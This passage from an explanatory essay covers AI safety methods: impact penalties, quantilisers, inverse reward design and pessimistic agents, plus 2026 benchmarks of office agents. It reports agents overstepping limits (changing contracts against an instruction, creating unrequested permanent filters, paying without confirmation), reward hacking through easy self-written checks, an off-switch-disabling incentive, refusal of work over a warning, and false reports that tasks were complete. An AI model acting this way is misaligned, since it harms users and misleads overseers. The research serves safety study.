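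Most of those papers used older methods than today's chatbots. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) examines newer systems, using 219,655 ideas generated by AI research agents. The ideas were more alike than human papers in the same areas, and closer to the agents' starting literature than later human work was. A scientist using such an agent could discard the dull ideas, so the raw output may overstate how much these agents narrow research in practice.

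*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited, though this depends on how scientists use it. This can be consistent with the narrowing, because papers can be more novel individually while becoming more alike as a group, as happened with the stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

The narrowing may also be temporary. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes theoretical models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI leads scientists to favour small advances in well-understood areas, and only highly capable AI makes bolder research worthwhile. Hao and colleagues would like AI tools that help scientists collect new kinds of data, not only analyse existing data. Until such tools are common, the narrowing is another case of accumulation. Each scientist has good reason to choose a topic with plenty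 of data, and the loss appears only when too many make the same choice.

### How far observation can be trusted

People can misread causes even from detailed records. Researchers tried to work out whether new AI models had raised developers' output. As a check, they tested a made-up release date in August 2025 and found as large an "effect" as for the real releases. Developers had been using AI more every month, so almost any date would have seemed to show an effect.

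The companies that make AI products also hold most of the data. The public learned about Facebook's memos because a newspaper obtained them, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is its own early assessment, which outsiders can't check by repeating the training. In 2026 Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, study about 250,000 conversations each. Under the terms described in Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the researchers chose their own questions and could publish unflattering results, but they saw only Claude's summaries of groups of conversations.

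Anthropic reviewed these summaries first and withheld or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of them, partly to avoid revealing how people had got around its safeguards. It also left out business customers. Each study used a separate random sample, so researchers couldn't follow the same people over time, as they would need to do to detect a slow loss of skill or judgement. They still had more access than outsiders usually get, but the company set the terms.

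People also tend to find only the effects they look for, and OpenAI had not been looking for sycophancy. But looking for a problem can lead researchers to find one that isn't there. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a fault in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading summaries.

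At both Facebook and OpenAI, some of the early signs of problems were complaints that didn't match the main metrics. Facebook heard from a publisher, and a few of OpenAI's testers thought a model felt off. Companies could take such complaints more seriously with little effort. But they presumably receive many others that don't point to a real problem, and nobody has published a count of those.

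## Impact measures: penalising an agent for changing too much

Companies that watch a product after release can correct a side effect only once it has begun. Some researchers have tried to build caution into an agent's objective before anyone uses the agent. Suppose a robot gets more reward the sooner it carries a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward doesn't account for the vase, so the robot knocks it over to save a second. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room may also contain lamps, cables and pets, and nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone.

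An impact measure makes the list unnecessary. It is a number for how much the agent's action changes the world, and the designer subtracts it from the task reward:

total reward = task reward − λ × impact

Here λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty. The agent can still do jobs that require some irreversible change if the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. For example, it could break eggs to make an omelette, but it wouldn't break the vase just to save a second.

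In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans explain that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so leaving things as they are is a rough substitute for knowing what people want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) similarly argues that a random change to a fairly good environment is more likely to be very bad than very good. Penalising all change still seems crude, since some changes are good. As with Fisher's mutations, the argument for it is weaker where things are already going badly, such as in a hospital during an epidemic.

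Most of the methods described here date from 2018 to 2021, when researchers tested them on agents that learn simple computer games by trial and error. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) discusses one of them, attainable utility preservation, as a way to keep AI systems from seeking power. In *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel reviewed the proposals and still found "low impact" hard to define formally.

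### Choosing a baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split every such penalty into a baseline and a measure of how far the world has deviated from it. They compare three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
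- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action, but had taken all its earlier ones.

Using the starting state as the baseline requires no prediction, but it penalises the agent for everything that has changed since, including the movement of a clock's hands. The inaction baseline penalises the agent only for differences it has made, but it requires predicting what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to fix a fault in the inaction baseline. The example below of a vase on a conveyor belt illustrates this fault.

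None of these baselines has to be a good state of the world. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out, researchers who study side effects use a baseline to measure change, not to judge how well an agent performs.

### Measuring the deviation

A simple measure of deviation is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But once the robot has broken one vase, it can never return to the baseline, so the penalty is already at its maximum and breaking another 99 vases does not increase it.

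Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability avoids this by considering every state the agent might want to reach, not only the baseline. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

*R*(*x*; *y*) = expected value of γ^*N*

where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y* by the best route, and γ (gamma) is a discount of 1 or slightly less. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all *n* possible states *s*:

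impact = (1/*n*) × Σ max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current state; *s*), 0)

Each additional broken vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty keeps growing.

Attainable utility preservation, the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states with goals. It uses Q-values, a standard quantity in the study of agents that learn from rewards. The Q-value of an action for a goal is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then pursues that goal as well as possible, with later rewards discounted:

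*Q*(state, action) = reward now + γ × expected value of the best *Q* in the next state

The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals. The agent does not pursue these goals, but it pays for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(state, action) − *Q*ᵢ(state, doing nothing)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ Σ *Q*ᵢ(state, doing nothing)

The sums run over all the auxiliary goals *i*. The division makes the result independent of the units the designer uses to measure them.

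The auxiliary goals can be random, because a factory robot that breaks an expensive machine becomes worse at almost every goal that involves the machine, probably including the one the designer meant to specify. Turner and colleagues assume that designers will notice mistakes and correct the objective, so until then the agent mainly has to avoid destroying anything needed to achieve the corrected objective.

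Relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility preservation counts gains as well. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more than it could if someone switched it off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling the switch. But a penalty on gains also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

### A worked example

Suppose a box blocks an agent's path to a door. The agent can push the box into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it, or take a slightly slower route round it. Two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 8 if the agent does nothing, so the penalty is divided by their sum, 18.

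| Option | Task reward | First goal | Second goal | Penalty ÷ 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Push the box into the corner | 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.333 |
| Go round | 0.9 | 9.5 | 8 | 0.5 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.028 |

With no penalty, the agent pushes the box, because 1 is more than 0.9. Going round becomes better when

0.9 − 0.028λ > 1 − 0.333λ

which happens once λ passes about 0.33. If λ passes about 32, the penalty for going round exceeds its reward of 0.9, and the agent does nothing.

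This range is wide only because going round does so little damage. If going round left the first goal at 5 instead of 9.5, the agent would do it only for weights between 1.8 and 3.2. A cautious designer who started at 10 and lowered the weight by 3 at a time would then see the agent do nothing at 10, 7 and 4, and push the box into the corner at 1. If going round left the first goal at 4.5, no weight would make the agent go round.

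Lindner and colleagues describe this danger in general terms and cite a 2017 warning by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to language-model agents and tune its strength based on observed losses.

### Tests on small boards

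The first tests used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with different combinations of baseline and deviation measure for 10,000 games on each of three boards.

On one board, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent's task is to reach another square, and it doesn't need to touch the sushi to do so. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would change the world irreversibly. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Agents with either of the inaction baselines left the sushi alone, since the customer would have eaten it if the agent had done nothing.

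On another board, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Undoing its own work to reduce the penalty in this way is called offsetting. The stepwise baseline prevented it by penalising the agent only once for moving the vase.

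The last board had a box that could get stuck in a corner. The simple measure based on returning to the baseline failed because moving the box in any direction made the exact starting position unreachable. Relative reachability and attainable utility both worked on this board, and with the stepwise baseline they succeeded on all three.

These results slightly overstate how well the penalties work, because for each penalty on each board, Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. A designer who had such a measure could use it as the reward.

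Turner and colleagues used five boards and gave their main agent 30 random auxiliary goals. They also removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. In the table, "yes" means the agent got the best possible result.

| Agent | Keeps box out of corner | Avoids bumping into person | Leaves off-switch alone | Rescues vase for good | Lets pallet pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
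| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Counts only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No model for looking ahead | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The relative reachability agent failed two tests because it used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would have passed every test with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains. The table is therefore better evidence about these design choices than about whether it is better to measure states or goals.

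Five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect on the board with the box. If an agent's ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to its ability to achieve another, the designers would have needed an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect the box. But these boards have only dozens of states and one possible side effect each, so a few random goals can easily cover everything that matters.

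### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which every square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living square with fewer than two or more than three dies. These rules can turn a small disturbance into a large one. The agent walks around the grid and gets points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns earn no points, and many are fragile. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep creating yellow cells at random.

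Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by running the level for another 1,000 steps after the agent finishes and comparing where the green cells tend to be with where they would have been without the agent. The score is roughly the amount of moving, adding and removing needed to turn one arrangement into the other. They warn developers not to train agents on this score, because an agent trained to protect green cells would not have learned to avoid side effects in general.

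They tried a simple penalty for every square that differed from the starting state. On levels without spawners, a weight of 1 reduced damage to green patterns from 35% to 21% of the possible maximum, and the share of building tasks completed fell only from 48% to 42%. With spawners, the penalty caused interference. When agents had to remove patterns, a weight of 0.5 raised the disturbance of yellow patterns from 9% to 91%, because the agents kept destroying new cells to restore the original scene. On levels where agents only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

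In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried attainable utility preservation on SafeLife, a game with billions of states, too many to give each one a random value. They trained a neural network to compress the game screen into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary goal. The number had no particular meaning to the designers. The table compares the resulting agents with agents trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

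| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Removing | About 75% | About the same |
| Building, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

One arbitrary goal did surprisingly well. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can help detect the damage. But using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than using one. They had expected the opposite from the gridworlds and could not explain the result.

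The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the easy building levels, the same default settings left just over half of the side effects rather than 28%. Turner and colleagues tested agents on the same levels used for training, usually eight at a time, and side effects tended to increase when they used more levels. On two of the tasks without spawners, agents given a simple penalty for changing the starting state did less damage but also earned less reward. On tasks with spawners, these agents usually earned no reward.

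### What the repairs cost

The stepwise baseline removes the reason to put the rescued vase back, but agents sometimes ought to undo what they have done. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline now includes the broken vase and the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

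They therefore recommend measuring from the start of the task. To prevent bad offsetting, the designer can keep rewarding the agent while the task stays complete, so that breaking the rescued vase would lose reward. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to do this might also outweigh the penalty for other side effects. Many tasks, such as running a factory, also never finish. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a diagram of causes to separate the purpose of a task (an intact vase) from the means (an open door), but admit that they can do this only for tasks with a clear end.

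To deal with interference, the 2020 paper gives the agent credit for possible future tasks it can do, but only those it could also have done if it had stood still. If the agent needs *m* steps to reach a future goal and an imaginary agent that has done nothing so far needs *k*, the credit is γ raised to the larger of *m* and *k*. Saving the sushi then earns no credit, because the imaginary agent has let the customer eat it and can never complete a task that requires it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in a world without chance events. In their sushi test, an approximate version reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per game. The exact version ran out of memory on a board with three boxes and three coins.

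Delayed effects also cause problems for the stepwise baseline. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the fall is part of the baseline. The usual fix is to run two simulations in which the agent does nothing further, one with the action and one without it, and compare the results. Turner and colleagues show how much this matters for an off-switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so comparing Q-values gives a penalty of only 1. A simulation in which the agent never disables the switch ends in shutdown, so comparing against it gives a penalty of about 250.

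But the simulated agent takes one action and then freezes, which can make ordinary behaviour look dangerous. If it jumps, for example, it can't plan its landing. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next.

Doing nothing can be dangerous in reality too. If a self-driving car stops steering on a winding road, it crashes. If the impact measure uses inaction as its baseline, the agent can cause any damage that the crash would have caused, such as spilling coffee in the car, without being penalised. The designer can use a safer baseline, such as following the road, but has to find a suitable one for each kind of task.

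The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the world. Suppose relative reachability ignores travel time (γ = 1) and the description records only whether a vase is intact or broken. Breaking the vase puts one of two states out of reach, so the impact is 0.5. If the description also records which of ten shelves an intact vase stands on, breaking it puts ten of 11 states out of reach, and the impact rises to 0.91 even though the vase is no more valuable. An object that the description leaves out has no effect on the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that people could give more weight to the states they care about, and attainable utility preservation lets designers choose goals in a similar way. Either remedy requires some of the work that impact measures were supposed to save.

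Lindner and colleagues give a related example of a chemical plant run by an agent that is penalised for each kilogram of waste. The agent may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Raising the penalty doesn't make it prefer the oxygen process, and a high enough penalty makes it shut down the plant. The penalty would also discourage an agent from using a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. To treat these changes differently, the agent needs information about which ones people consider harmful.

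### Effects the agent does not predict

An impact measure compares two predictions, one for acting and one for doing nothing. If the agent's model predicts the same future in both cases, the penalty is zero, even if the real effect is large. Impact measures can therefore help when the objective omits a value, which is route (a), but they help much less when the agent fails to predict an effect, which is route (b).

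The experiments mostly avoid this difficulty. In the 2018 tests, the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, and most of Turner and colleagues' agents had a perfect model of the whole board. The SafeLife agents had to learn from experience, but they played for millions of steps and the damage happened close by. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that effects further away may not show up in the auxiliary goals.

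Suppose an agent with an impact penalty had to choose a refrigerant in 1930, knowing all the chemistry of the time. It would predict the same ozone layer with or without CFCs, so the penalty would not account for ozone damage. However, it might have predicted that CFCs would last for decades and spread everywhere. An atmosphere without CFCs would then be out of reach for a long time, and relative reachability would penalise that loss even if nobody knew what harm CFCs could do.

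This is the best case for impact measures as a protection against surprises. They can penalise a change that the agent foresees even when its harm is unforeseen. But the designer would have needed to include trace gases in the description of the world, and the penalty would also have discouraged harmless long-lived gases, as would a strict version of the European Environment Agency's precaution.

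Better prediction would reduce the number of missed effects, but an agent that could trace all the effects of its actions would find that nearly every action has an enormous impact. Helping an old woman across the road changes which children are born, and moving about can eventually change the weather. The agent would do nothing unless the impact penalty had a very low weight, and then it would no longer avoid the harms that matter.

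Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing probabilities instead of single predicted futures. If a storm next year is as likely after the action as after inaction, it adds nothing to the penalty, even though the particular storms would differ. This resembles Greaves's reply to cluelessness, in which unknown effects cancel out in the expected value. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact measure that compared probabilities in this way, although SafeLife's scoring does something similar after the game ends.

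Attainable utility also measures what the agent can achieve, which may differ from what people can achieve. If an agent writes all of someone's letters and the person gradually loses the skill, the agent can still write them as well as before, so its attainable utility for an auxiliary goal of producing good letters does not fall. Designers could measure people's abilities instead, but the agent would then need to model people as well as the world.

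### Many agents with small effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. This proxy can be poor when many agents act at once. For example, each cover letter on Freelancer.com hardly changed what employers could learn from letters in general. An agent that compared the world with and without its own letter would have found almost no impact and sent the letter.

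A higher weight does not always solve this. Suppose the fish in a lake die out if people take more than 1,000 in a season, and 5,000 agents each order one fish for a user. If any one agent did nothing, the others would take 4,999 and the fish would still die out. Each agent's contribution to the extinction is therefore zero when measured against its own inaction, so raising λ adds no penalty for it.

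A company could instead calculate one penalty for all its agents, using a baseline in which none of them acts. This would measure the effects of the policy rather than of a single action, as route (c) requires, but it is far harder to predict how a whole market will respond than whether a vase will break.

Even a penalty for the whole company can fail if its competitors do the same thing. Suppose five companies run 1,000 of the fishing agents each. If one company stopped all of its agents, the other four would still take 4,000 fish, so none of the five penalties would include the loss of the fish. Saving the fish would require a limit on the total catch.

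## Other ways to make an agent cautious

An impact penalty doesn't limit how hard an agent searches, so a strong search will probably find any gap in the penalty. Some researchers have tried to limit the search itself, or to make the agent less sure of what people want. Most of this work is mathematical, but in 2026 several groups tested how cautiously language models behave when they can send emails, edit files and spend money.

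### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, proposed the quantiliser in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts with a trusted source of actions, such as the trades a sensible human trader might make. It ranks the actions by expected earnings, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, with probability proportional to how often the trader would choose it.

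At *q* = 1 the agent simply imitates the trader. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it comes to choose the most profitable thing the trader could conceivably do. In between, discarding the other actions multiplies the probability of each remaining one by at most 1/*q*, which gives a guarantee:

expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the source

If one in a million of the trader's choices would crash the market, a quantiliser with *q* = 1% causes a crash at most once in 10,000 choices. An agent that maximised profit would crash it every time if that made the most profit. The guarantee covers any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten one.

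A smaller *q* brings better results, but each tenfold reduction adds less than the last. If the estimated values of the trader's choices follow a bell curve, the best 10% are on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, the best 1% are 2.7 above it, and the best 0.1% are 3.4 above it. Each of these two reductions multiplies the permitted risk by ten and adds less than one standard deviation of value.

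The guarantee depends on how safe the source is. If 2% of the trader's choices are harmful and those look the most profitable, a quantiliser with *q* = 1% makes a harmful choice every time. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. Even human behaviour, the obvious candidate, causes side effects. A quantiliser that copied the refrigerator engineers of the 1930s would probably have used CFCs.

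Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. If an agent makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The trader's risk over the same number of choices would be about 1%. The problem can be worse for plans with several steps. Suppose a harmful plan requires three unusual steps, and the trader takes each of them 1% of the time, independently, so the trader completes the plan once in a million attempts. A quantiliser that applies *q* = 1% to each step separately could take all three every time. It could apply *q* to whole plans instead, but then somebody has to supply a trusted distribution over long plans.

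The calculation also treats the harm from an action as fixed, which is wrong when harm accumulates. If quantilisers wrote everyone's cover letters, the same letter would do more harm than it did when the source wrote it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that weaker optimisation is probably not worthwhile, because it makes an agent worse at all planning, not only dangerous planning. How to build a quantiliser from a modern language model is also an open problem, according to a reply to a reader in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. The reply contrasts quantilisers with risk-averse AI systems, which would value each extra unit of a resource less than the last and so prefer a modest sure gain to a gamble on a huge one.

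Developers can also limit how far ahead an agent plans. In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues trained agents without rewarding them for anything beyond a short horizon, and used an overseer's approval to judge whether each step was sensible. In one test, a language model wrote its own checks for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training created an incentive to write easy checks. The short horizon removed that incentive, because making the second step easier earned no reward at the first. But the overseer then has to forecast long-range effects, and people have a poor record of doing that.

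### Treating the stated goal as evidence

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which the agent treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants. Designers usually try a reward in a few test settings and keep it if the agent behaves well. The reward is therefore evidence mainly about how the designer values things that occurred in those settings.

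Their main example is a robot that crosses a map of dirt paths and grass. The designer rewards it for reaching a target and makes grass slightly costly. The test maps contain no lava, so the designer never thinks about lava. A robot that takes the reward literally gives lava a value of zero and drives straight through it. With inverse reward design, the robot considers many possible true rewards and weighs each by

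probability of the true reward × probability that the designer would have written the stated reward, given the true reward and the test maps

If grass were disastrous, the designer would have seen the robot drive over it in testing and changed the reward, so the robot can conclude that grass is tolerable. No test could have revealed a problem with lava, so it might be harmless or terrible. The robot then chooses the route whose worst plausible result is best. Suppose a detour loses 5 points, and crossing lava could score anything from +100 to −100. The worst result is −5 for the detour and −100 for crossing the lava, so the robot takes the detour. In simulations, robots that reasoned this way crossed lava far less often than robots that took the reward literally.

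This helps with route (a), where the objective leaves something out, provided the agent notices that it is facing something new. But almost every real situation is new in some way, so a robot that treated everything new like lava would hardly move. Planning for the worst case also leaves out the possibility that the new thing is very good.

### Pessimistic agents that ask for help

In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter applied similar pessimism to beliefs about how the world works. Their agent considers many models of the world and updates the probability of each as it learns. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. It then judges each plan by the worst result that any selected model predicts.

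Suppose three models have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A familiar plan earns 6 points under all of them. A new plan earns 10 points under the first two models but loses 20 under the third. An ordinary agent picks the new plan because its average is higher (7 points). The pessimistic agent needs all three models to reach 95%, so it compares the plans' worst scores, −20 and 6, and keeps to the familiar plan. If the designer lowered the level to 85%, the agent would drop the third model and choose the new plan.

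An agent this cautious might never learn anything, so it can hand a decision over to a mentor, either a person or a program already known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before, even if the designers can't say which events worry them. The agent can't rule out a model in which everything goes wrong after some unprecedented event until that event occurs, so if it is pessimistic enough, it keeps taking such models seriously.

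The proof assumes that the agent's models include these pessimistic ones, and the ideal agent would need far more computation than any real system has. The mentor may also cause an unprecedented event. Some serious harms are not unprecedented events in any useful sense. For example, each tankful of leaded petrol was much like the one before, and the harm came from burning billions of them.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

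A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty keeps a language model close to an earlier version of itself, which learned to predict human writing. In 2024 Cohen and Hutter, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, showed that an agent under this penalty can still do things a person wouldn't do, even though the penalty seems to rule them out.

The problem is that a predictor of people is not the same as the people. When a situation is unlike anything in its training data, a good predictor can't be sure what a person would do, so it gives some probability to actions that the person would always avoid. For an agent that takes an action for certain, the divergence at that step is

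log₂(1 ÷ probability of the action under the trusted policy)

Suppose a careful engineer would disable a safety system once in a trillion times. If the trusted policy is the engineer's own, an agent that always disables the system diverges from it by about 40 bits. If the trusted policy is a predictor that gives the action a probability of one in 1,000, because it has never seen the engineer in such a situation, the divergence is only about 10 bits. A limit of 20 bits would stop the agent in the first case but not the second. An agent might gain by creating strange situations, where the predictor is least certain and the penalty is weakest. A quantiliser that uses such a predictor as its source has the same weakness.

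Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show this failure exactly as the theory describes it, but they trained a language model and found signs that the theory may matter in practice. They suggest a stricter predictor, which gives an action a high probability only if every plausible model of the person does, and otherwise asks for help. Like the pessimistic agent, this predictor needs someone available who knows the answer.

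### How often office agents do harm

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on imitation versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, documents and file storage. Of its 44 tasks, 20 measure only whether the agent does the job. The other 24 tempt it to do something harmful, such as sending confidential figures to an outsider or deleting protected emails. An agent that does nothing in these 24 tasks scores zero, and one that does irreversible harm scores below zero.

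With full instructions, the agents succeeded in 39–64% of trials on the ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in 7–33% of trials on the tempting ones. The second range is weak evidence of how often agents act unsafely in everyday use, because Li and colleagues designed those tasks to provoke violations. The six models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

More capable models were not consistently safer. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate on the ordinary tasks but also tied for the most unsafe actions (23%) in the main comparison. GPT-5.4 had the fewest (7%), partly because it refused to work in 39 runs after the test system displayed a warning that authentication was off. Agents without instructions for the services almost never did anything unsafe, because they could do very little at all.

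A rule meant to make agents cautious sometimes had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues told agents to ignore commands hidden inside documents, because attackers use such commands to hijack agents. In one task, a legal review said not to amend any contracts until the client had been notified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed this instruction, treated it as a hidden command to ignore, and changed all five contracts. In other tasks, agents did more than they were asked. Asked to clean up an inbox once, Opus created more than 23 permanent filters.

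### Teaching a model to confirm what it cannot undo

Developers could train an agent to recognise which actions are irreversible and ask first. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office called EffectWorld for this purpose. Every tool in it carries a label for one of four effects:

| Effect | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
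| Pure | Only calculates | Work out the date of "next Friday" | Don't calculate what is already known |
| Read | Looks without changing anything | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct | Move a meeting | Read the current state first |
| Destructive | Can't be taken back | Delete an event, send an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

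An email counts as destructive because the sender can't make people forget what they have read. Agents must also avoid repeating an action that takes effect again each time, such as a payment. A program replays all the agent's actions and checks them against the labels, so no person or AI model has to judge whether the agent behaved safely.

Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on examples of good behaviour in this office. Its success rate on new tasks of the same kinds rose from 53% to 99%. The number of irreversible actions it took without confirmation fell from 94 in 498 tasks to none. On a harder set that included unfamiliar kinds of office task, success rose from 52% to 81%.

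Kovalenko and Redchych then moved the model to an online shop with tools it had never seen. Its success rate rose from 74% to 83%, but it was less careful than the untrained model. The untrained model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times in 547 tasks, while the two main trained versions did so 24 and 37 times. The trained versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks that involved buying something. Kovalenko and Redchych call this partial transfer, which seems to overstate how well the habit of confirming transferred. The model had apparently learned to ask before using particular office tools rather than before doing anything irreversible.

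The model had not seen the labels in training. When Kovalenko and Redchych added them to the tool descriptions and renamed the tools in a third of the office examples, unconfirmed actions in the shop fell only from 24 to 19. Another version trained to prefer good actions over bad ones took just 5 unconfirmed actions, but its success rate in the shop dropped to 67%. A version that learned to turn down requests its tools couldn't serve took 64.

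The same thing happened with three other small models, which each took 1 or 2 unconfirmed actions in the shop before training and between 6 and 45 afterwards. Those models had completed very few shop tasks before it, so some of what looked like caution was probably failure to act. All the models have at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may learn the general rule more easily.

An agent can also seek confirmation too often. When users asked for a cancellation and said the agent didn't need to check with them, the untrained model succeeded only 32% of the time because it often hesitated. Training raised the success rate to 96% or more.

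### When an agent can't tell what it has done

Even a careful agent can repeat an irreversible action if it doesn't know that the first attempt worked. Suppose it charges a customer's card and the connection fails before a reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the charge went through or the request was lost. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Jiapeng Li (2026) studied this problem with nine models and 25,930 simulated runs.

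When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before trying again, and they repeated the action in just 0.5% of runs. When the original request was delayed, they repeated the action in 56% of runs. The check found nothing, so they sent the request again, and then both requests took effect. When the network delivered a request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of runs. That figure reflects the network more than the agents, which saw no error.

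Li proves that checking can't solve the problem of delay. A request may have been lost, or it may arrive after the agent has given up waiting. Every check gives the same answer in both cases until the delayed request arrives. An agent that always finishes the task when the request is lost must send it again, so it also sends it again when the request is only delayed, and the customer pays twice.

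Waiting works if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When every delay was 90 seconds, a program that made agents wait two minutes before checking got the action done exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs, and each run took about 50 simulated minutes.

Changing the tools so that actions were safe to repeat worked much better than making the agent wait. An idempotency key is a label the agent attaches to a request so that the service carries it out only once, however many copies arrive. When every tool accepted such keys, repeated actions fell from 28% of runs to 4%. When delays varied and a program attached the keys automatically, 94% of runs succeeded, in a minute and a half on average.

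The agents were sometimes more careful when they had less information. When the strongest models had no way to check an action, they asked a human operator for help in 87% of runs and repeated the action in 13%. When they could check an action, they repeated it about 30% of the time, because they trusted a check that couldn't detect a delayed request. This supports Cohen and Hutter's idea of asking a mentor, but the simulated operator always knew what had happened. The agents also have to realise that they need help, and in 90% of the runs with a repeated action, they reported that the task was complete.

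### Favours that harm an absent team

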